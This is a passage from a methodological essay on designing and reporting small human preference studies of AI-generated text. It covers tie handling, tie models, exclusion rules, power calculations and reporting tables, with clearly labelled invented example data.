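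The losses between questions were much larger. Scientists rated a criticism's significance only if they had judged it correct, and its evidence only if they had also judged it at least marginally significant. Of the 908 criticisms with correctness ratings from two scientists, only 743 have two ratings for significance and 583 have two for evidence.

These losses were also uneven. For AI criticisms that no human reviewer had made, the number of papers with data fell from 79 for correctness to 71 for evidence. For AI criticisms that a human reviewer had also made, it fell only from 81 to 80.

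The rule is sensible, but it makes the later scores hard to compare. GPT-5.2 scored 97.1% on evidence, against 92.2% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper, but it also made more incorrect criticisms, which the evidence score excludes. The combined measure avoids this problem because it counts every criticism in the denominator. A preference study would have the same problem if it asked raters which text was more moving only when they had found both texts clear.

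Some criticisms are missing because the AI reviewers were limited to five per paper. The human reviewers had no limit and averaged 8.8 per review. Kim and colleagues consider the limit a stricter standard for the AI reviewers, and they average within papers so that longer reviews don't dominate. But averaging can't account for which criticisms a reviewer left out. If the limit led the AI reviewers to keep only their strongest points, it would have raised their scores.

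### A tie is an answer

Suppose 40 raters compare authors A and B, and 18 choose A, 10 choose B and 12 report a tie. Researchers commonly calculate A's rate in one of three ways.

| Treatment of ties | Calculation | A's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 18/28 | 64% |
| Count each as half a win | 24/40 | 60% |
| Keep them in the denominator | 18/40 | 45% |

The 64% is A's share among raters who had a preference, and the 45% is its share among all raters. B's share among all raters is 25%, so the 45% does not mean that most raters preferred B. A single percentage is not enough to describe the result. For example, a split of 9 wins for A, 5 for B and 26 ties also gives A 64% of decisive judgements, although most of those raters had no preference. Reporting all three counts avoids the problem.

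Kim and colleagues report that scientists judged GPT-5.2 to have matched or exceeded the top-rated human reviewer in 48.6% of 109 assessments. Readers could easily misread this figure because it counts ties as successes for the AI. The human reviewer was strictly better in the other 51.4%.

Dropping ties and splitting them give the same significance test if the analyst calculates the variance correctly. Let t be the share of ties. A score of 1 for a win, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss has a variance of (1 − t)/4 when the authors are equally likely to win. With this variance, A's lead is

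(18 − 10)/√(18 + 10) ≈ 1.51 standard errors

which is also the result for the 28 decisive judgements alone. The usual mistake is to enter 24 wins out of 40 into a binomial test as if every judgement were decisive. This raises the exact p-value from about 0.18 to 0.27.

Lee measured how often ties occur in Chatbot Arena. Among model pairs with at least 200 decisive judgements, the median tie rate was 11.4%, but it rose to 21.1% among pairs with margins of 10 points or less. Ties are therefore more common in close comparisons, which already need the most data. At a 21.1% tie rate, a study would have to collect about 1,330 judgements to get the 1,051 decisive ones needed to detect a 55% win rate.

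Lee also recalculated the margins with ties dropped, split, or counted against whichever model came first in a fixed order. With ties dropped, the 10th-percentile margin was 13.3 points and the required number of judgements was 186. Splitting ties lowered the margin to 10.5 points and raised the required number to 300. Counting ties against the first model lowered the margin to 9.3 points and raised the required number to 385. Lee concludes that including ties makes preferences harder to detect.

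The numbers are less reliable than this conclusion suggests. They roughly match the formula for 95% power, not the 90% that Lee states, and the starting margin of 13.3 points conflicts with the 8.2 points in Lee's main results. Also, counting ties as losses for the first model is pessimistic only when that model is ahead. When it is behind, the extra losses increase the margin.

The calculation for split ties also ignores their smaller variance. Whether a study drops ties or splits them, the total number of judgements it needs for 90% power is about

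2.63/((1 − t)δ²)

where δ is the margin among decisive judgements. Lee's method divides by (1 − t) twice. That would be correct for a study with no tie option, if raters without a preference chose at random.

### Should raters be able to report a tie?

This difference is a reason to offer a tie option. If 30% of raters have no preference, forcing them to choose adds noise, and the study needs about 43% more judgements. The advantage shrinks if raters with weak preferences report a tie to save effort, because the study then loses information about those preferences.

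Im and Färber asked readers from other sciences to compare original summaries with GPT-4o-mini's simplified versions, and included a "no difference" option. When asked which version sounded more natural, readers chose "no difference" in 42 of 92 judgements and the original in 14, which leaves 36 for the simplified version. They describe these judgements as more balanced than those on understanding, where 73 of 92 favoured the simplified version.

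Readers found no difference in nearly half the judgements. When they did name a winner, they chose GPT's simplified version 72% of the time. Forcing them to choose every time would probably have produced a win rate of about 62% and hidden how often they had no preference.

In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (Miletić and Falk, 2026), twenty language-technology researchers each compared 20 pairs of paragraphs, one written by a human and the other GPT-3.5's revision of it. They could answer "strongly A", "slightly A", "slightly B" or "strongly B", with no option for a tie. On average, they rated the revisions 0.44 points clearer on a scale from −2 to 2, but the difference in trustworthiness was only 0.08 points.

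Miletić and Falk also report that many texts showed no clear preference. Raters could not give a neutral answer, so a neutral score could only come from averaging opposite answers, such as "slightly A" and "slightly B", and it reflects disagreement rather than indifference. On trustworthiness, some raters clearly favoured the human texts and others strongly favoured the revisions, which explains at least part of the small average. In interviews, raters expressed less confidence in their "slightly" answers, and they may have used some of these in place of a tie.

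Even a genuine tie need not mean that two authors are equally good. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) examined three datasets of votes between models, in which 30–40% of votes were ties. Ignoring ties when updating the models' ratings improved predictions of later results by 1–3%. If ties were good evidence of equal strength, ignoring them should have made predictions worse. Two answers may tie because the prompt is so easy that both are good, or so hard that both are bad. A study can separate these cases by offering "both good" and "both bad" as different options.

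### Models that include ties

The Bradley–Terry model does not include ties as an outcome. Analysts often enter each tie as half a win and half a loss, but *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) argues that modelling ties explicitly is more natural. *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* (2025) found that Bradley–Terry rankings performed poorly when a large share of comparisons were ties. That paper mainly studied automatic scores, so the result may not apply to human judgements.

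In the Rao–Kupper model of 1967, a rater names a winner only if one text seems better by more than a certain threshold. *Tied Pools and Drawn Games* (2025) gives the probability that author i wins as

πᵢ/(πᵢ + θπⱼ)

where π is an author's strength and θ, which is at least 1, sets the threshold. The probability of a tie is whatever remains after both authors' chances of winning. When θ is 1, ties are impossible.

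Davidson's model of 1970 treats a tie as a third option whose strength depends on the geometric mean of the two authors' strengths. The three outcomes have probabilities in the ratio

i wins : j wins : tie = πᵢ : πⱼ : ν√(πᵢπⱼ)

A larger ν means more ties, and setting ν to 0 gives the Bradley–Terry model. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) points out that Davidson's model separates whether the rater names a winner from which author wins. The Bradley–Terry model still describes which author wins. The Rao–Kupper model doesn't allow this separation because its threshold affects both.

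For the 18–10–12 split, Davidson's model gives a strength ratio of 1.8 to 1, with ν about 0.89, and the Rao–Kupper model gives about 1.57 to 1, with θ about 1.91. Both reproduce the three counts exactly, so these data cannot be used to choose between them. Without a tie option, A would win 64% of the time under Davidson's model, because the tied raters would split like the others. A would win 61% under the Rao–Kupper model, because raters who saw little difference would split more evenly.

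Data on several author pairs can in principle distinguish Davidson's model from the Rao–Kupper model. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) notes that both predict fewer ties as authors become less evenly matched, and Lee found this pattern in Arena. With the values of ν and θ above, both models predict about 31% ties between equal authors. If one author wins 90% of decisive judgements, Davidson's model predicts 21% ties and the Rao–Kupper model 17%, a difference of 4 percentage points that a small study could not detect.

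Neither model therefore adds anything to a study of one author pair, which can just report the counts. With three or more author pairs and many ties, Davidson's model is a reasonable choice because it keeps the familiar meaning of the strengths. It usually assumes the same ν for every author pair, which could be wrong if two configurations of one model write nearly identical texts.

### Quality checks and exclusions

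Chakrabarty and colleagues excluded participants who spent less than 30 seconds per comparison or who used AI to write the short explanations required for each choice. They also flagged general readers for possible exclusion if an explanation was generic, off topic or inconsistent with the choice.

The 30-second minimum is lenient. Two excerpts can total 900 words, which take nearly four minutes to read at an ordinary 240 words a minute. Anyone who finished such a pair in 30 seconds cannot have read it properly, but someone who read only one excerpt would easily pass. A fixed minimum is also more likely to exclude fast, honest readers on short text pairs, so a limit on words per minute is fairer when lengths vary.

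Excluding people who used AI to write their explanations is reasonable, because the AI may also have made the choice. But this exclusion could change the result if people who rely on AI for writing also like AI prose more. The detector, Pangram, did not misclassify any of the study's human excerpts, but an explanation of two or three sentences gives it much less text to analyze.

Judging whether an explanation contradicts a choice leaves the most room for bias, because someone has to read the choice to apply the rule. If that person knows which text came from the model, their expectations can influence whom they exclude. They should therefore not know who wrote the texts or how the exclusion would affect the win rate.

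A few exclusions can decide the outcome of a small study. Suppose the human writer wins 66 of the invented study's 120 judgements against model A, or 55%, with a p-value of about 0.3. Each rater made five of those judgements. Removing two raters who always chose the model leaves 66 wins out of 110, or 60%, and lowers the p-value to about 0.045. Raters who always choose the model may be careless or may like its writing.

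Researchers should fix their rules for missing judgements, ties and exclusions before they see any choices, and report the results with and without the exclusions. Four optional rules allow 16 versions of the data, and a team that can pick among them has well over a 5% chance of finding a significant result when no preference exists. The safest attention check uses a separate text pair, such as one in which half the sentences of one text are out of order, so that a rater's reaction to the authors being compared cannot affect whether the rater passes.

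Text pairs can end up with the same number of raters even if some lost more raters than others. In the literary study, every text pair within a condition has the same number of general readers, so the researchers presumably replaced the people they excluded. Replacing them restores precision, but the new raters must pass the same checks, so any bias from those checks remains.

The total loss can also hide a serious problem in one comparison. The table uses made-up figures to show how the invented study could report its losses.

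| Author pair | Assigned | Skipped | Rater left | Excluded | Ties | Decisive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human writer against model A | 120 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 14 | 94 |
| Human writer against model B | 80 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 11 | 60 |
| Model A against model B | 40 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 9 | 19 |

The study lost 33 of its 240 judgements (14%), not counting ties. The losses were 10% and 11% for the two comparisons with the human writer but 30% for the comparison between the models. With only 19 decisive judgements left in that comparison, one model would have to win at least 15 (79%) for a significant result. If all 40 assigned judgements had been decisive, 27 wins (67.5%) would have been enough.

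## What published studies report and what they should report

Readers can judge a small study only if they know how many raters, texts and judgements each result is based on. Many published evaluations leave out some of these numbers, and hardly any explain how the researchers chose the sample size.

### What surveys of practice have found

Steen and Markert read 58 papers from 2017 to 2019 that introduced a summarisation system and had people evaluate it. The papers contained 95 human evaluations, but fully described how many annotators took part and who judged what for only 26 of them, including 6 of the 49 crowdsourced ones. A typical description, such as 100 summaries with three judgements each, could fit a study with three annotators or one with 300. In 32 of the 58 papers, at least one evaluation had no statistical test.

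Card and colleagues found similar gaps in papers from a 2019 conference. The largest recent survey, *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), covers 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people evaluated long generated texts.

| Survey | Sample | Total number of raters missing | Number of texts or samples missing | Any statistical analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steen and Markert, 2017–2019 | 95 evaluations | 61% | 1% | 51% |
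| Card and colleagues, 2019 | 117 comparisons | 28% | 7% | not counted |
| Mei and colleagues, 2024–2025 | 284 papers | 23% | 15% | 9% |

Researchers may now report the number of raters more often, but nothing here suggests that they do more statistical analysis. The fall from 51% to 9% doesn't prove that practice got worse, because the surveys cover different tasks and define statistical analysis differently. Only 22% of the papers in the recent survey used pairwise comparison, so there is little evidence on preference studies in particular.

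The finding on planning is much firmer. None of the 284 papers used a power analysis to choose its sample size, so the true share among similar papers is unlikely to be much above 1%. The median study had 170 samples and three annotators, and ordinary tests did badly with three annotators in Steen and Markert's simulations.

*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia et al., 2026) gives a more encouraging picture of documentation. The study used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025, then scored each task by the share of relevant details its paper reported. Reporting improved steadily until 2021, and more slowly after a major group of conferences introduced a checklist in 2022. Papers consistently gave less detail about model evaluations than about the creation of new datasets. The score includes recruitment, pay,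 training and agreement between annotators, but not significance tests or power, so higher scores don't show that statistical planning improved.

Researchers don't always give a useful answer when a form asks about power. *JUDGEBERT* (2025) includes a completed evaluation datasheet that puts the power at 0.33, but this figure is for two automatic metrics, not the judgements of the study's five human evaluators. In *QFrBLiMP* (2025), the answer to the same question is still template text, with a power of "X" for models "X and Y". *Evaluation Cards* (2026) has better questions, covering detectable effects, preregistration and dependence between observations, but it is too new for anyone to know whether researchers will answer them. None of these surveys or checklists shows that researchers now plan their sample sizes better than they did in 2019.

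### A power calculation for model judges

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) reports a power calculation. The study tested whether language models favour their own answers to medical questions. Eight models answered 620 questions, and each then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing the models' names. The researchers calculated that 114 observations would detect a 65% win rate with 90% power. The planning formula gives 117, so their arithmetic is sound.

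The calculation assumes independent observations. Each ranking compares the judge's own answer with seven others, which gives 620 × 7 = 4,340 comparisons per judge. The seven comparisons in one ranking share an answer, so they tend to have the same result. Even if a judge ranked the answers at random, any two of the seven would have a correlation of 1/3. The design effect would then be 1 + 6 × 1/3 = 3, and the 4,340 comparisons would be equivalent to about 1,450 independent ones. That is still far more than 114, so this dependence is not a problem.

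The number of judges limits the study more than the number of questions does. All eight models favoured their own answers on the study's main measure. If each judge were equally likely to lean either way, the probability of all eight leaning the same way would be 1 in 128. But the eight come from only four model families. If models from the same family count as one judge, the four results in the same direction have a two-sided p-value of 0.125. The study is strong evidence about these eight judges, but adding questions would provide little more evidence about other judges.

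The 65% target also applies to a secondary measure, the share of competing answers that a judge ranks below its own. The researchers compare this share with 50%, but a model that writes better answers should beat 50% without any bias. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its competitors and Qwen 3.8 27B above only 18.8%, yet both favoured themselves on the main measure. That measure compares the rank a judge gives its own answer with the average rank the other judges give the same answer. It is the better test of bias, but the paper has no power calculation for it.

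The calculation also doesn't cover the smaller analyses, such as a check that removed the scoring criteria and used only 100 questions. For Qwen 3.8 27B, the bias in that check was 0.16 positions, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.35. The interval includes both zero and the 0.32 found in the full study, so the check can't establish whether the bias disappeared.

The 620 questions also span 30 medical specialties, or about 21 each. Judging by the width of the published interval for the overall bias, a comparison of two average-sized specialties could reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.4 positions, a third of the overall bias of 1.22. The researchers found no clear evidence that bias depends on specialty, but moderate differences could have gone undetected.

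### A power calculation for human rankings

Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, tested methods meant to improve a model's theory of mind, its ability to infer what a person thinks and feels. Fifty people ranked replies from four versions of GPT-4o, and another 50 ranked replies from five versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Neither group showed a significant preference (p = 0.52 and p = 0.94). The researchers had calculated that 37 and 30 people would be enough for 80% power, so they concluded that the differences were probably subtle.

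How subtle depends on the effect they planned for, a Kendall's W of 0.10. W measures how closely people's rankings agree, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. With k options and a mean rank of R̄ᵢ for option i,

W = 12 × Σ(R̄ᵢ − (k + 1)/2)²/(k³ − k)

Suppose one of the four GPT-4o versions beats each of the others by a margin δ, and the other three are equally good. The formula then reduces to W = 2.4δ². A W of 0.10 means a margin of 0.20, or a 70% win rate, so people choose the better version more than twice as often as each alternative, although Gong and colleagues describe this W as weak but perceivable agreement.

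With 50 people, the study had over 90% power to detect a 70% win rate, but only about 32% power to detect a 60% win rate. To reach 80% power, it would have needed about 150 people for a 60% win rate and about 600 for a 55% win rate. The result is good evidence against a large shared preference for one version, but the study would probably have missed a 60% preference, which many people would not call subtle.

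Independence is less of a problem here. Each person ranked replies in three rounds of conversation, which gave about 150 rankings per group. But the published p-values match a test with 50 people per group, so the analysis evidently didn't treat each person's three rankings as independent.

W can also be low when people have strong but opposite preferences. Participants' comments suggest that this was partly the case, since some wanted sympathy before advice and others wanted a short list of things to do. Gong and colleagues acknowledge this diversity, which weakens the case that people could hardly tell the versions apart.

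The subgroups are much too small to support the conclusion drawn from them. Participants chose among six topics, and the smallest group supplied nine rankings from three people. Because different versions came first on different topics, the researchers infer that the models' theory of mind is limited. But chance alone would produce different winners. If all four GPT-4o versions were equally good, the probability of the same one coming first on all six topics would be about 1 in 1,000.

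A power calculation can allow for dependence directly. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a simulation with clustered ratings, which gave over 99% power with about 20 fully rated items. The simulation used the effect already observed, so it has the usual weakness of power calculated after a study. The paper sensibly limits the claim to the overall comparison, not individual items.

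For the invented study, a better statement might read:

> The primary comparison is the human writer against model A. We will assign 120 judgements to 24 raters and expect to lose 20% to ties, dropouts and exclusions. With an intraclass correlation of 0.1 within raters, the remaining 96 judgements are equivalent to about 74 independent ones. This is enough to detect a 66% win rate with 80% power. We will not test specialists separately.

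A reader who thinks 0.1 is too low, or that 66% is too large a preference to plan for, can redo the calculation.

### A reporting table

Mei and colleagues offer a model paragraph for describing a human evaluation, with their own survey as the example. It covers who the annotators were, how they trained and how well they agreed. But it gives no reason for the sample size, and it reports 73% agreement on yes-or-no questions, while their methods section reports 81%. Counts that differ between author pairs and groups of readers belong in a table rather than a paragraph.

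The table below completes the invented study. The totals for assigned and decisive judgements are the same as before, and all other entries are newly invented or calculated from invented counts. The table includes text pairs and raters with at least one usable judgement. "Obtained" includes ties but not excluded judgements. The win rate is the first author's share of decisive judgements.

| Author pair and readers | Text pairs | Raters | Assigned | Obtained | Decisive | Win rate | 95% interval | Minimum detectable margin |
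|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Human writer against model A** | 40 | 23 | 120 | 108 | 94 | 62/94 (66%) | 55–75% | 14 points |
| General readers | 40 | 17 | 90 | 80 | 69 | 44/69 (64%) | 51–75% | 17 points |
| Specialists | 28 | 6 | 30 | 28 | 25 | 18/25 (72%) | 51–88% | 28 points |
| **Human writer against model B** | 40 | 23 | 80 | 71 | 60 | 27/60 (45%) | 32–58% | 18 points |
| General readers | 38 | 17 | 60 | 53 | 44 | 19/44 (43%) | 28–59% | 21 points |
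| Specialists | 18 | 6 | 20 | 18 | 16 | 8/16 (50%) | 25–75% | 35 points |
| **Model A against model B** | 28 | 20 | 40 | 28 | 19 | 12/19 (63%) | 38–84% | 33 points |
| General readers | 21 | 15 | 30 | 21 | 14 | 8/14 (57%) | 29–82% | 39 points |
| Specialists | 7 | 5 | 10 | 7 | 5 | 4/5 (80%) | 28–99% | none |

The minimum detectable margins are for 80% power. They come from the planning formula for cells with at least 25 decisive judgements and from the exact test for smaller cells. The last cell has no minimum detectable margin because five judgements can't reach significance.

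The intervals and margins assume that decisive judgements are independent, which keeps the arithmetic easy to check. A real study should calculate both using an analysis that accounts for repeated raters and texts. In the first row, an intraclass correlation of 0.1 within raters would reduce the effective sample size from 94 judgements to about 72 and raise the detectable margin from 14 to about 17 points.

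The columns help explain why a result is uncertain. The specialists' comparison of the two models began with only 10 judgements, then lost three to missing or excluded answers and two to ties. In the first row, the main limit is the number of raters, since 23 people made all 94 decisive judgements.

### Two ways to report five judgements

Here is an invented statement that claims too much:

> Specialists strongly preferred model A to model B (80%), while general readers showed no clear preference. Professional training therefore helps readers recognise model A's better writing.

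Here is a more careful statement of the same data:

> Five specialists gave seven usable judgements on the two models: four for model A, one for model B and two ties. We did not test this result. Among all readers, model A won 12 of 19 decisive judgements (63%, 95% interval 38% to 84%), so we cannot tell from these data which model readers prefer.

The first statement omits the count. If one specialist had changed one answer, the 80% would have become 60%. "Strongly" is misleading because the split is lopsided but the evidence is weak, with an interval from 28% to 99%. The statement also leaves out the ties, which made up two of the seven usable judgements.

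The contrast with general readers is no better supported. Model A won four of five decisive judgements from specialists and eight of 14 from general readers, a difference with an exact-test p-value of about 0.6. Even a clear difference wouldn't show that the specialists' training caused it.

The careful version is also more useful to anyone planning another study, because they can add its counts to their own.

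### Plans and very small cells

The reporting table has nine win rates, and a team that chooses its headline result after seeing them will tend to choose the most striking win rate. Preregistration prevents this. Before collecting any judgements, the researchers publish a dated plan that names the primary comparison, the smallest margin that matters, the analysis, and the rules for ties, exclusions and stopping. They can still explore the other comparisons, as long as they label them exploratory.

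A test of five judgements would be useless even if preregistered, so studies should report very small cells descriptively. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) introduces software that reports no statistics for samples below 15. Arawjo says simulations only loosely informed this limit, and an exact interval remains valid below it. In the table above, the interval from 28% to 99% is worth printing because it shows readers that they shouldn't rely on the 80%. Significance stars or a ranking based on that cell would encourage them to rely on it.

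Arawjo also warns against bootstrap intervals for samples under 100. In the extreme case where all five raters choose the same author, every bootstrap sample is also unanimous, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%. The exact interval for five wins out of five runs from 48% to 100%.

### Releasing individual judgements

Card and colleagues recommend that researchers share anonymised raw data from human evaluations. They recommend this because published papers rarely reported how much raters varied, so they had to estimate the variation from the few large datasets they could get. Steen and Markert released their data and code, which anyone planning a similar study can use to estimate the variation between annotators.

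A useful data file for a preference study has one row for each assigned judgement, including those that raters never gave. Each row should identify the rater, the pair and both texts. It should also record each text's author, the prompt, the reader group, the question, which text appeared on the left, and the choice or tie. Including reading time and the reason for any exclusion lets others test the study's exclusion rules.

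Readers can't tell from a total such as "62 of 94" whether two raters or one brilliant story produced most of the human writer's lead. With rater and text identifiers, another researcher can leave out each rater or text in turn, estimate the intraclass correlation, or fit a better model.

Replacing names with codes may not keep people in a small group anonymous. Six specialists described by profession, age and city could be easy to recognise, so researchers may need to publish broader categories and ask participants for consent to share their data. If copyright prevents researchers from releasing the stories, they can still release the judgements with an identifier for each text.

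### What small studies can do

Card and colleagues argue that underpowered experiments don't provide convincing evidence of progress, and that researchers should weigh the pros and cons before running one. This is right for small differences, but a study is underpowered only for effects below a certain size. Fifty independent judgements are enough to detect a 70% win rate with 80% power, which may be all the precision a team needs to decide whether to replace a plainly worse model.

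Small studies can also improve the design of later ones. Participants in Gong and colleagues' study complained that the models jumped to solutions without asking questions, repeated advice they had already tried, and suggested crisis lines when someone merely felt down. Developers can act on these complaints, and a later study can measure how common each one is, which the comments alone don't show.

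Small human studies matter more as model judges replace human raters. Mei and colleagues used language models to screen papers, and their counts imply that the share of long-form generation papers with any human evaluation fell from about 61% in 2023 to 43% in 2025. Given the bias that Ansari and colleagues found, model judges shouldn't simply replace human raters.

Arawjo describes how a few human judgements can correct many automatic ones, a method called prediction-powered inference. The model judges every text pair, people judge a random subset, and the basic estimate is

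average of the model's judgements + average difference between human and model judgements in the subset

If the model favours one author too often, the second term removes that bias on average. The gain in precision depends on the correlation between human and model judgements. Arawjo suggests that the method is worthwhile when the squared correlation is at least 0.4, and that a judge below 0.2 is too poor to use. At 0.4, with the best weighting and a very large number of model judgements, 40 human judgements would give about the same precision as 40/(1 − 0.4), or 67, human judgements alone.

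Several small studies can also answer a question together that none could answer alone. One study with 40 judgements can reliably detect only a 72% win rate. Five such studies have 200 judgements, enough to detect about 60% if the true win rate is the same in all of them. If it varies between studies with a standard deviation of 5 points, the variance of the combined estimate is

0.25/200 + 0.05²/5

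and the detectable win rate rises to about 62%. That is still far better than any of the five alone.

Combining studies works only if they address the same question about comparable authors and researchers publish them whatever the result. Significant results from small studies exaggerate the preference, so pooling only those would produce an estimate that looks precise but is too large. An inconclusive study can still contribute to a later estimate if its counts and data are available. Publishing the texts also helps, because new raters can judge the same pairs after a company has withdrawn the model that wrote them.
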